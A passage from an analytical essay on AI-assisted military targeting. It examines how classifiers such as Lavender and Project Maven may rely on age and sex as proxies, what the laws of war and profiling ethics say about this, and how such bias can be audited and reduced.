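A man in a war zone might make a similar calculation when deciding whether to stay out of the fighting. In the invented territory, the model flags 70% of male fighters and 2% of civilian men at the middle threshold, so staying a civilian cuts a man's chance of being flagged by 68 percentage points. At the low threshold, it flags 85% and 8%, and the benefit rises to 77 points. The benefit would fall sharply only if the army flagged men almost indiscriminately. If it flagged 98% of male fighters and 60% of civilian men,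 for example, the benefit would be 38 points. Lowering the threshold therefore does not automatically push men into armed groups by changing their chances of being flagged, though this calculation leaves out anger, revenge and pressure from neighbours.

War can also change the features without changing anyone's loyalties. People who flee bombing change their address, and many in Gaza also changed phones. The book by Unit 8200's commander lists both changes as suspicious features. If Lavender used them, the bombing could have made more civilians look like militants.

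The employers in Coate and Loury's model are right about the workers they reject. But an army that records dead civilians as combatants can go on being wrong, because the false records seem to confirm its judgments without making them correct.

### Project Maven's record in Somalia, Syria and Iraq

Data on the outcomes of AI-assisted strikes are scarce. The main attempt to compare civilian harm before and after an army adopted such software is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties. It covers American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, according to Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts.

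| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths went along with the increase in strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 deaths reflect a higher death rate per strike. With so few strikes in the earlier period, the rise from one in seven to one in five could easily be due to chance.

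The comparison also cannot separate the software's effect from that of other changes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed the requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be hurt. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. And according to Kraus, the special operations troops in Somalia at first found Maven useless and disconnected it, so it may not have affected any attack until well after December 2017. Airwars concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but the figures do not show that it increased harm either.

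The casualty counts are even weaker evidence about the role of age and sex. The early Maven models detected people and vehicles in drone footage, which is a different task from scoring how likely a person is to be a combatant. More than half of their detections were wrong. A crew might have judged a detected person by his build or his companions, but the counts don't record how the crew decided or whom it left alone.

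In October 2019, while American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. According to Shabibi, the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

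Maven correctly detected a vehicle. People then decided it was a threat, perhaps because it was 300 metres from the raid. Three men in a vehicle may have looked more dangerous than a family would have, but the public account doesn't show whether the commander knew who was inside.

Supporters of Maven argue that better detection would save civilians. One member of its team blamed the 2021 Kabul strike on delays in getting AI onto drone feeds. Kraus writes that Maven played no part in that strike, which contradicts Just Security's suggestion that an algorithm might have flagged the car. Software that spotted children near a target could help, but it is less clear that such software would have corrected the analysts' belief that Zemari Ahmadi's water containers held explosives.

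Even the military may not know whether AI was involved in later strikes. On 2 February 2024 the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that computer vision had helped to find them. One strike, on a parked car, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The military accepted that it had killed a civilian. When Airwars and The Independent asked about the software while reporting *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part, and then said the military had "no way of knowing".

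Al-Rawi was a young man, but his family says he was a bystander, so his death would not be evidence of demographic profiling even if Maven had chosen the car. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's own assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. Outsiders therefore have less official information to compare with their own counts in Somalia.

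## Whether a real correlation justifies using age and sex

Most fighters in most wars are men, and most of those men are young. Bad labels, shortcuts and false records can exaggerate this pattern, but they did not create it. An army that corrected those errors would still have to decide whether it may use a man's age and sex as evidence against him.

### Fewer mistakes, but for whom?

The best argument for using age and sex is that ignoring them leads to more mistakes. In the invented population, 4% of military-age men and 0.1% of everyone else are fighters. Suppose a district has 100,000 residents, a quarter of them military-age men, and an army can act against 800 of the people who make repeated night journeys towards a border. The table compares choosing those 800 at random from all such travellers with choosing them only from the military-age men among them.

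| Whom the army picks from | Fighters | Civilian men of military age | Other civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who makes the journeys | 143 | 159 | 498 |
| Only military-age men who make them | 364 | 436 | 0 |

If the army only wants to question people, picking men finds two and a half times as many fighters as ignoring age and sex would, and disturbs a third fewer civilians. Anyone who wants the army to ignore age and sex has to accept the extra mistakes or give it better evidence.

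If the army attacks the 800 instead, picking men still reduces total civilian deaths by a third and spares 498 women, children and older men. But almost three times as many civilian men die, because the army now aims every attack at men instead of spreading the attacks across the population. More than half of the dead are still civilians. Picking men is less bad than the other rule, but that is not enough to make it acceptable.

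Attacks on men can also kill women whom an army would never select as targets. Just Security's *Embedding Gender in International Humanitarian Law* cites a study of Syria from 2011 to 2016 that found shelling and aerial bombardment caused 75% of civilian women's deaths from the violence and 49% of civilian men's. Men were more likely to be shot. The figures do not show whom the attackers were aiming at, but they are a reminder that a rule for choosing targets does not protect people who are near a target.

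### What the laws of war require

People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't one. In the 2025 SIPRI report, Laura Bruun and Marta Bo conclude that someone breaches this duty by acting on a flawed AI recommendation without considering possible bias or checking further. Negligence may be enough for a breach, even if nobody intended the harm.

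What is feasible depends on the situation. A soldier under fire may have seconds to decide, but an army choosing which night to bomb a man's home usually has longer. Abraham's sources said that officers in Gaza checked only that a suspected junior militant was a man. If that is true and the officers had time for better checks, they probably did not do everything feasible.

Additional Protocol I also requires an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian to consider him one. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at West Point, explain in a Lieber Institute article that the treaty's drafters replaced "presumed" with "considered" to avoid confusion with a separate presumption about prisoners, and because some delegations wanted a rule that soldiers would find easier to understand. States differ on how much doubt triggers the rule. Britain applies it only to "substantial doubt", while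 under Norway's manual attackers weigh the doubt against the consequences of not attacking.

Being a man of military age cannot be enough to remove the doubt, however strict the standard. The protocol defines civilians as everyone who is not a combatant and makes no exception for young men. If age and sex were enough, the rule would protect no civilian man in that age group. Just Security similarly concludes that being a "military-aged male" cannot be a shortcut to identifying combatants.

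This problem remains even when most of the group are fighters. Suppose 90 of the 100 men in a village fight for an armed group. An officer could say that any one of them is 90% likely to be a fighter, but an officer who orders attacks on all 100 knows that he will kill ten civilians. The legal tests concern a person's own acts or role, and the other 90 men's conduct does not change what those ten have done.

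The probability also depends on which group the officer assigns a person to. One of the ten might be a man from that village who is also a schoolteacher and a commander's brother. His chance of being a fighter would differ depending on which of these descriptions the officer used, but his legal status would be the same.

### Is it discrimination?

The laws of war also ban "adverse distinction", their term for discrimination. The list of forbidden grounds includes sex, race and religion, and ends with "any other similar criteria", which could cover age. Bruun and Bo describe four conditions, drawn from interpretations of human rights law:

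- The treatment is unfavourable to the person.
- Someone in a relevantly similar situation is treated differently.
- The difference is based on an identifiable characteristic, such as gender, race or age.
- The difference has no objective and reasonable justification.

If an army attacks a civilian man on evidence it would have considered too weak to attack a civilian woman, the first three conditions are met. The argument would be about the fourth, and the army would cite the correlation between sex and fighting as its justification.

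Removing the sex field from a classifier might not prevent discrimination. Human rights law also recognises indirect discrimination, in which a uniform rule harms one group more than others. SIPRI gives the example of serving every prisoner the same meal regardless of religious dietary rules. A model that raised everyone's score for phone habits more common among men might discriminate in the same way.

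The ban clearly protects prisoners and other people in an army's power, but states and lawyers have not settled whether it also applies to attacks. Some states and experts believe it does. Bruun and Bo leave the question open, but argue that either way, states have to prevent discriminatory effects in targeting because they must take constant care to spare civilians.

### The Pentagon's manual before and after 2023

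Since the United States has not ratified the protocol, American officers rely heavily on the Defense Department's Law of War Manual. From 2015 the manual stated that customary law, the unwritten but binding rules that arise from states' general practice, contained "no presumption of civilian status". In doubtful cases, commanders could act on whatever information they had, but not on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". W. Hays Parks, a former military lawyer whose views probably influenced this position, had complained that a presumption would put the whole burden on the attacking force.

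Even under that version, an officer would have struggled to defend an attack based only on a man's age and sex and the district he was in. But the officer did not have to start by assuming that an unidentified man was a civilian.

The Department of Defense reversed its position in July 2023, after criticism from academics and politicians. Commanders now "must presume" that people are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This presumption is the starting point for a commander's good-faith judgement and, according to a footnote, it does not bring courtroom rules of evidence into combat. The department also added a section on verifying targets. In its announcement, it stressed that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance".

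The revision does not settle how much information is enough. Its passage on the presumption sets no required probability and does not mention age or sex. An officer could therefore argue that a classifier's high score "indicates" that a man is a fighter, even if the score depended heavily on his age and sex. A military lawyer writing for the Lieber Institute objected that some doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that legal advisers could not tell a commander how certain he must be to overcome the presumption.

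Nasu and Watts thought the new rule went further than the treaty, because commanders must apply it from the outset and not only when they are in doubt. They also considered it unsettled whether customary law requires any such presumption. *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) called the change a mistake that could endanger civilians and warfighters. But Michael Meier, a senior Army legal adviser, wrote that the presumption "already reflects U.S. practice". Another Lieber Institute article examined his claim against existing military guidance. If Meier was right, the revision would have changed few decisions. *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War* (Voss, 2023) also predicted a limited effect and warned of confusion about how to apply the revision.

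There is no known later revision of the passage, so the presumption still appears to be the department's official position as of December 2026. However, the department now has fewer people to help commanders apply it. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the department cut key staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that American forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts, and that the backlash may lead the department to restore part of the programme.

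The number of deaths does not prove that the cuts caused them. In *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, Zahn (2026) adds that the military has not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025. Without a fuller account, outsiders cannot tell whether officers treated unidentified men as civilians when in doubt.

### Where the lawyers disagree

Some experts cited by SIPRI think very general target profiles are unlawful because the law requires officers to assess each person in context. Others think the law gives armies broad discretion to decide what a target looks like. Bruun and Bo argue that, even with this discretion, a criterion may be unlawful if it is unreasonable and leads to systematic errors that the army could have foreseen.

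Past mistakes matter under this test. After an American crew mistook adolescents for military-aged men in Uruzgan, the US military could hardly claim that the same mistake by a video model was unforeseeable. In an article on the ICRC's blog, Bruun and Bo add that taking steps against bias may be a legal obligation as well as good practice. This is their own view, not an official ICRC position.

The ICRC has moved away from treating sex as a sign of legal status. According to Just Security, the ICRC reconsiders the old assumption that women are non-combatants by default in its updated commentary on the Third Geneva Convention, the treaty on prisoners of war. The ICRC is more cautious about the presumption of civilian status. Its study of customary law does not list the presumption as a separate rule, though the accompanying commentary is favourable to it, according to Nasu and Watts.

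Just Security argues that armies in practice apply the rules rigorously before attacking a woman but seem to apply them less strictly to young civilian men. It would be better to remove this difference by requiring the same strong evidence of conduct or role for men than by attacking women on weaker evidence, which would put more civilians in danger.

Deeks is more hopeful about prediction. She thinks algorithms could reduce human bias and help the military follow the law if people make the final decision and treat a prediction as one piece of evidence among several. The weight they give it should depend on the model's past accuracy and on whether other intelligence supports it, though that support adds little if it relies on the same traits as the model. Developers would also have to test the model carefully and keep retesting it. She warns that carrying a weapon is a poor indicator of how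 dangerous a man is in Yemen or Afghanistan, where many men carry one.

In one of her examples, the US military developed a missile-defence program to fire at anything in the upper atmosphere, where it could reasonably treat every target as hostile. It later used the program at lower altitudes, where some aircraft were friendly, and shot down two of them. An army could make a similar mistake by taking a classifier designed to suggest whom to investigate and using it to decide whom to attack.

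### Profiling and the individual

Philosophers have had a similar argument about policing. In *Racial Profiling*, Risse and Zeckhauser defend using race in some police stops and searches, but only on the assumptions that race correlates with certain crimes and that using it prevents more crime than other measures that cost as much and disrupt as many lives. The second assumption can fail even if the correlation is real, because other information may already predict most of what race would.

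Risse and Zeckhauser argue that most of the harm of such profiling is "expressive", meaning it comes mainly from other injustices, which the search brings to the surface. One comparison they make is with men aged 15 to 40, who commit a disproportionate share of violent crimes. They think hardly anyone, including these men, is offended when the authorities screen them instead of elderly women.

This argument might justify stopping more young men at a checkpoint, though men who have seen soldiers take their neighbours away may find a stop more threatening than an airport search. The argument does not extend to killing. Risse and Zeckhauser use torture as an example of a harm that is not expressive, because it hurts whatever else is happening in society, and the same is true of death. They also note that profiling is more controversial when the threat is less immediate, when people cannot expect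 the measure, and when it imposes a heavier burden. A strike on a man asleep at home meets all three conditions.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defends generalisation more broadly in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argues that evidence supposedly specific to an individual also relies on generalisations. For example, a witness's testimony is evidence only because witnesses are usually right. But he accepts that it can be wise to ignore a trait such as race even when it is relevant, because people tend to give it too much weight.

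Many people object that everyone has a claim to be treated as an individual. A chapter in the collection edited by Voeneky and colleagues argues that this claim cannot rule out all judgements based on groups. If it did, it would also rule out judging people by their past, since someone's record is useful only because people who have behaved in a certain way tend to do so again. The chapter proposes instead that acting on a sound statistical profile can be fair when nothing better is available, but is unfair if the decision-maker knows, or could easily find out, that the profile is wrong about the person being judged.

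The duty to verify a target is stricter, because it requires doing everything feasible, not only what is easy. The chapter also treats ignoring available evidence as a statistical mistake. If most borrowers in a neighbourhood default but self-employed women there usually repay, a bank should judge a self-employed woman from that neighbourhood by the repayment record of self-employed women there. Likewise, someone who knew that Ahmed Zaidan was a reporter should have compared his travel with that of other reporters, not with that of the average Pakistani phone user.

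### The problem of purely statistical proof

A well-known puzzle in the philosophy of law is why statistics alone seem inadequate as proof even when they make a claim probable. In L. Jonathan Cohen's version, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 have paid. Any spectator is therefore 50.1% likely to have got in without paying, and civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely than not. Yet it seems wrong for the organisers to win a case against a spectator picked at random. By the same reasoning, they could win against all 1,000, including the 499 who paid.

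One explanation is that good evidence should depend on the fact it is supposed to prove. If a man had bought a ticket, a witness would probably not have seen him climb the fence, but the attendance figures would be much the same. Age and sex have the same weakness, because a 25-year-old male fighter would still be a 25-year-old man if he had never joined the fighting. An intercepted order telling him where to plant a bomb is better evidence, because it would probably not exist if he were a civilian.

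Another explanation is about incentives. If courts fined people for being in the crowd, buying a ticket would not protect anyone. Likewise, if an army attacked men purely for their age and sex, staying out of the war would not make a man any safer.

Neither explanation justifies banning statistical evidence altogether. Courts accept DNA matches, whose value depends on how rarely two people match by chance. A military attack is also not a punishment, and the laws of war allow an army to attack a conscript who has never hurt anyone. But the objection to relying on age and sex remains, because they do not distinguish a fighter from a civilian man of the same age.

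### When a mistake kills someone

The same probability can justify a search without coming close to justifying an attack. If the only aim is to minimise expected harm, an army should act against a person when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *F*),

where *p* is the chance that the person is a fighter, *C* is the harm of acting against a civilian, and *F* is the harm of leaving a fighter alone.

Suppose needlessly searching a civilian does 1% as much harm as missing a fighter. A search is then worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 1%, so the 4% base rate among military-age men would be enough to justify one. If killing a civilian is nine times as bad as letting a fighter go, *p* has to be above 90% to justify killing. The 4% base rate and the 45% for a man who makes the night journeys are both far below that.

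Many people would refuse to weigh an innocent person's life in this calculation. Risse and Zeckhauser note that, under many moral theories, innocent people who threaten nobody have a right not to be attacked. Someone who believes in that right still has to decide what to do when it is unclear who is innocent, but cannot justify an attack by a lower total number of errors alone.

The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. A man whom soldiers wrongly stop at a checkpoint can show his papers or name his employer, which may correct the army's records. If they kill him, he can no longer do so, and the army may record him as a fighter. When officers can safely keep watching someone, they should therefore demand more certainty before attacking than the formula suggests.

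Waiting can also get people killed. If a man is driving a suspected car bomb towards a crowd, leaving him alone could do enormous harm, and there may be no time for another check. But the reason for attacking him would then be what he appears to be doing, and his age and sex would add little.

Age-based rules can seem fair when everyone eventually benefits from them. Risse and Zeckhauser give the example of car insurance, which costs more for young drivers and gets cheaper as they grow older. But a civilian who is targeted and killed at 25 because young men are more likely to fight will never reach the age at which the rule would have favoured him.

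### Three uses of the same information

Using age and sex is easiest to defend when they only determine whom to investigate more closely, because the correlation helps an army most when it has too few analysts, and later evidence can still clear the person. The army should still investigate some women and older people. Otherwise it will not learn how many fighters it is missing, and, as Risse and Zeckhauser point out about terrorism, groups will try to recruit people whom the authorities never search. Closer attention can also be harmful if it leads to detention or abuse, as it did for some of the boys in Shoker's account.

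Using age and sex to rule someone out is more complicated. A rule against selecting women or apparent children could save civilians, and an army that wrongly spares someone can usually reconsider. But the rule will also miss some fighters, who may go on to kill others, and it gives armed groups a reason to recruit women and children. Expectations about who is dangerous can also lead people to overlook good evidence. During the search for the Washington-area sniper in 2002, the authorities expected a white man working alone. Risse and Zeckhauser report that the two Black men responsible are believed to have passed through roadblocks with incriminating evidence in their car.

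Age and sex alone do not justify an attack, and ruling women out does not strengthen the case against the men who remain. Cases in which age and sex add to strong evidence are harder to judge. In the invented population, if an army observes behaviour that is 1,000 times as likely from a fighter as from a civilian, a military-age man has a 98% chance of being a fighter and a woman has a 50% chance. An army with a 90% threshold would attack him and spare her, although both behaved the same way. A lawyer who thinks armies have broad discretion might accept this, while one who applies the ban on adverse distinction to attacks might not.

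An officer could test how much the case for an attack depends on a person's age and sex by describing the evidence without them. If a drone crew has watched someone bury a bomb in a road, the case is just as strong when the officer leaves out that the person is a young man. If the crew has seen only someone travelling at night to a relative's house, leaving out his age and sex may remove most of what made him look dangerous.

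## How reliance on proxies can be tested for and reduced

An officer cannot remove the influence of age and sex from a score that a model has already calculated, and someone has to test the model to learn how large that influence is. Researchers have developed most of the tests and remedies using photographs and data on loans and traffic stops, where they can often check whether a model's answer is right. An army fighting a hidden group usually cannot confirm who is a combatant, which weakens nearly every method.

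### Comparing errors between groups

The most direct test is to run data on confirmed civilians through the classifier and compare false positive rates by sex and age. SIPRI suggests states could look for discriminatory outputs this way during weapons reviews, the legal checks that many states must carry out before adopting a new weapon.

In the invented territory of 500,000 men and 500,000 women, the model flagged 2% of civilian men and 0.01% of civilian women. If auditors had 10,000 confirmed civilians of each sex, they would expect about 200 flagged men and one flagged woman. That would be enough to show a large gap, but not to measure the women's rate. A single district might have too few 15-year-old boys to measure their rate at all.

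The auditors also have to be right about who is a civilian. Suppose they draw 10,000 men at random and count them all as civilians without checking. About 400 of them would be fighters, and the model would flag 280 of those along with 192 of the 9,600 civilians. The auditors would report a false positive rate of 4.7%, when the true rate is 2%. If they used only people who are easy to confirm as civilians, such as teachers and clerks, they might underestimate the rate, because such people may lead more regular lives than traders or refugees.

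A gap in error rates shows which groups are misclassified more often, but not why. The cause could be a shortcut, a biased list of suspects, or accurate probabilities for groups with different base rates. Audit results also go out of date. Colijn and Podar warn that a model loses accuracy when the world changes and nobody retrains it, so an audit done before a mass flight of refugees would be a poor guide to the errors afterwards.

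### Changing one trait and watching the score

Auditors can better identify what affects a score by changing one trait and keeping everything else the same. If the classifier has a field for sex, they can switch the value and recalculate the score. But if the model infers sex from travel data, the score would stay the same, and changing that data would also change evidence the army wants the model to use.

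Software can replace the background in a video or alter a person's build. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) describes a routine for making such edits to images. One program proposes and makes the edits, another rejects any that changed what the label depends on, and people check a sample of the accepted ones. The routine then compares each edit's effect on the classifier's score with the effect of edits known to be irrelevant, because even those can change the score slightly.

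Tests should examine a model's score as well as whether it flags someone. Suppose a model adds 3 points for carrying a weapon, 4 for being a man and 2 for being in a certain valley, subtracts the same number for each that doesn't apply, and flags anyone whose total is above zero.

| Unarmed person | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Woman outside the valley | −9 | No |
| Woman in the valley | −5 | No |
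| Man outside the valley | −1 | No |
| Man in the valley | +3 | Yes |

Alavi shows that a search which stops once no single edit changes a decision can miss combinations of edits that do. If an auditor starts with the woman outside the valley and changes only her sex, or only her location, neither change produces a flag. The auditor might conclude that neither matters, although together they are enough to flag an unarmed man. Checking the score would have revealed both effects, since it moved by 8 points for sex and 4 for location.

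### Looking inside the model

Auditors who have a neural network's weights can train a second, simpler model to predict a person's sex from the network's internal values. Accurate predictions would show that those values contain information about sex, but not that the network's score depends on that information.

A more useful test removes the information about a proxy and checks whether the scores change. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) examines a similar correction method, which finds the direction in a network's internal values associated with an unwanted feature and suppresses it. A large change in the scores would suggest that the classifier had relied on that feature, but a small change would be less informative because the network might represent the feature in more than one way.

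To find the direction, auditors need examples labelled with the unwanted feature. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels automatically, using software that groups a model's decisions by the parts of an image that influenced them. The software worked poorly when the features were complex or the rare groups were very small, and both conditions would apply to civilian men near fighters in drone video.

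Auditors also need the supplier's cooperation. Some government representatives told SIPRI they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but it is unclear how many states agree. Some of the technical experts SIPRI cites think nobody can adequately audit military systems that use machine learning.

### Running known civilians through the system

Ahmed Zaidan's high score suggests a smaller test. An army could ask reporters, aid workers and lorry drivers for permission to run their phone records through the classifier. In the earlier example, all of the courier model's false alarms fell on people who travel for work, giving that group a false positive rate of 1.6%. At that rate, a model would flag about five of 300 volunteers, and the chance of flagging nobody is below 1%. At the model's average rate of 0.008%, even one flag would be unlikely. Testing a few hundred of these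 people could therefore reveal a problem that a random sample of 100,000 phones might miss.

Volunteering would be risky, because the army would learn where the volunteers had been and whom they had called, and an armed group might treat them as informers. The auditors would also have to keep the volunteers' identities from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to recognise those 300 people without improving it for anyone else. The test also covers only the kinds of innocent behaviour that someone has thought of. Colijn and Podar imagine a surveillance drone that begins to track aid convoys as suspicious. An auditor might test for that but overlook a local wedding custom.

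No public document shows that an armed force has run such a test on a target classifier.

### The outcome test and its flaw

Economists can look for unequal treatment without inspecting how decisions were made. In the United States, police search Black drivers' cars for drugs far more often than white drivers'. In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001) proposed comparing how often searches of each group find drugs. If police only want to find drugs, and searches of white drivers succeed more often, police should search more white drivers. Drivers carry drugs less often when they are more likely to be searched. In the model, police and drivers keep adjusting until searches of both groups succeed equally often, so a lower success rate for one group is a sign that police search its members on weaker grounds.

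On Interstate 95 in Maryland, searches found drugs on 34% of the Black drivers, 32% of the white drivers and 11% of the Hispanic drivers. Knowles and colleagues concluded that the data were consistent with no prejudice against Black drivers. Sanga (2009), in *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, repeated the test with all searches by the Maryland State Police in the same years, not only those on the interstate. The rates were 29.4% for Black drivers and 35.2% for white drivers, which suggests bias. Sanga thinks police may have changed their behaviour on the interstate because a lawsuit over racial profiling had focused on it. An audit of an army's most closely watched operation could likewise miss bias in its other operations.

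The test also has a flaw that more data cannot fix. A success rate is an average over everyone searched, so it can differ between groups even when officers apply the same threshold to both. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example in which some white drivers have a 75% chance of carrying contraband, some Black drivers have a 50% chance, and everyone else has a 1% chance. Officers who search anyone with a chance above 10% treat both groups the same, but they find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers.

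The flaw can also hide a double standard. Suppose an army is deciding whom to investigate among 200 men and 200 women. Half of the men have a 90% chance of being fighters and the other half have a 30% chance. Half of the women have a 60% chance and the other half have a 30% chance.

| Threshold | Men investigated, and share who are fighters | Women investigated, and share who are fighters | What the outcome test suggests |
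|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 100, 90% | 100, 60% | A lower bar for women |
| 20% for men, 50% for women | 200, 60% | 100, 60% | Equal treatment |

Both conclusions are wrong. In the second row, the men with a 90% chance raise the average enough to hide the hundred men whom the army investigates on evidence it would consider too weak for a woman.

Simoiu and colleagues developed a threshold test that estimates the search threshold itself from search rates and success rates across many police departments. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. Officers appeared to search white drivers when the chance of finding contraband was about 15%, but Black drivers at 7% and Hispanic drivers at 6%. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), so the outcome test pointed to bias against white drivers. The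 threshold test found the reverse, with thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. But different combinations of thresholds and risks can produce the same search data, so the estimates depend partly on the statistical model. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) adds that the test requires considerable statistical knowledge.

In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) offer a simpler repair. They infer a lower bar for a group only if officers search it more often and those searches succeed less often. They prove that this inference is correct under a condition that tends to hold when the groups are about equally hard to judge. Using 2.8 million police stops in California, they found widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic people in searches. In the invented example, the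 combined test would be inconclusive in both rows, so it would avoid both false conclusions but still miss the real double standard. The condition could also fail for an army that has spent years watching men, because it may find men much easier to judge than women.

These tests also have limits in war. They are designed to detect different thresholds, so they can miss a model that uses sex to calculate the probability and then applies one threshold to everybody. They also need reliable data on outcomes. A police officer who searches a car either finds drugs or does not, but an army may decide for itself whether a dead man was a fighter. If it records every unidentified man as a fighter, its attacks on men will seem to succeed almost every time, and the outcome test will suggest that it required stronger evidence to attack men than women. The tests are better suited to searches and detentions,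 after which someone can establish who the person was.

### Retraining the model

If a test shows that a classifier relies on sex or place, deleting those fields may not fix the problem, because other data often carry the same information. Most other remedies change how the model learns. Developers can rebalance the data so that unusual cases, such as unarmed young men near fighters, count for more. They can also train the model to reduce error in the group where it is highest, as in the hair-colour experiment.

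Retraining only a network's last layer, which combines what the earlier layers detect into a score, takes less computation than retraining the whole network. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that networks with ordinary training often learn the useful features as well as the shortcut. Developers can therefore keep the earlier layers and relearn the final weights on a small set of examples in which every group is equally represented. This does not always work, because the network may have discarded a useful feature before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) pointed this out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* and improved the results by drawing on all the layers.

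*SAGE* (2026) compares several such methods on the waterbird and hair-colour tasks, where ordinary training had reached 60.0% and 41.1% in the worst group.

| Method | Birds, worst group | Birds, average | Hair, worst group | Hair, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 93.3% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Training for the worst group | 89.9% | 92.0% | 88.9% | 93.9% |
| Learning from a first model's mistakes | 78.0% | 91.2% | 77.2% | 85.1% |
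| DISC, which uses no group labels | 88.7% | 93.8% | Not reported | Not reported |

These are large improvements, but they come from tasks with thousands of correctly labelled pictures. On a harder task with photographs of cats and dogs in varied surroundings, last-layer retraining reached 72.8% accuracy in the worst group and DISC reached 73.5%.

Delzer and Bender chose conditions closer to a military's, with little data, a very strong shortcut and hardly any exceptions to it, even in the data used to tune the model. With so few exceptions, they could not reliably tell which settings worked best. The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which generates images altered just enough to change the model's answer and adds them to the training data. Bender helped invent it, so a comparison by other researchers would be valuable. Delzer and Bender also cite earlier independent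 comparisons in which ordinary training sometimes did as well as the remedies.

Other methods look for features that predict the label equally well everywhere. A developer could train on data from several provinces and penalise the model for using features that work in only some of them. This might stop the model from treating one valley's terrain as a sign of a fighter. It would do little to reduce reliance on sex if nearly all known fighters in every province were men, because sex would then look like one of the most stable features.

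### Fixing one shortcut can expose another

Removing a single shortcut can make a model worse for some people. In the points example, the unarmed man outside the valley had a total of −1 and avoided being flagged only because his location took off 2 points. If developers stop the model from using location, his total rises to +1 and the model flags him. The total for the man in the valley falls from +3 to +1, but the model still flags him. Both totals drop to −3 only when the developers also remove the points for sex.

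Alavi uses a simplified model to prove that this can happen and to calculate when it will. Accuracy in the worst group never falls as developers deal with more shortcuts, but accuracy in other groups can fall. An army that has corrected its classifier for place should therefore recheck how the classifier treats men.

Training on edited images, as Alavi does, avoids having to label every example by group, but it depends on the quality of the edits. If software meant to replace the background behind a fighter also erases his rifle, and the image keeps the label "fighter", the model would learn that an unarmed man can be a fighter. In one of Alavi's simulations with otherwise clean data, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy in the worst-performing group to zero, although a standard technique that discourages extreme weights made the method somewhat more tolerant of such errors.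 When software found the shortcuts and made the edits, the method beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than it had with exact edits.

### Why the remedies need trustworthy labels

To reduce a classifier's errors on unarmed civilian men near fighters, developers have to know which men in the data are unarmed civilians. Newer methods need fewer of these group labels but rarely do without them entirely. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) gives each training example its own weight and needs group labels only for a smaller validation set, which developers use to check and tune a model. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) explains that methods that infer the groups in the training data still need such labels to specify which bias to remove. Even when a method trains without group labels, researchers may use them to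 choose the final version, as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) did for every method it compared.

The groups also shrink quickly as attributes are combined. Two sexes, three age bands, ten districts and two kinds of recorded status already make 120 groups. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) warns that giving extra weight to a handful of rare examples does not supply the variety they lack.

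Training a model to improve on the group it classifies least accurately can harm civilians if the labels are false. Suppose the data contain 500 unarmed civilian men who were near fighters, and officials recorded 300 of them as fighters after strikes. A model that relied on weapons would correctly classify those 300 as civilians, but each would count as an error. The training would then concentrate on those 300 and push the model to flag unarmed men as fighters.

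A small set of reliable labels can help a great deal. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) tests a method that uses such a set to reweight other training data. Even when up to 40% of the labels in that other data were deliberately corrupted, accuracy in the worst group fell only slightly. The paper recommends spending a limited labelling budget on the quality of the small set. For an army, that would mean carefully investigating a few thousand people rather than collecting more strike records. But the errors in the test were simulated, while a military's errors may be systematic, and its investigators may make the same ones.

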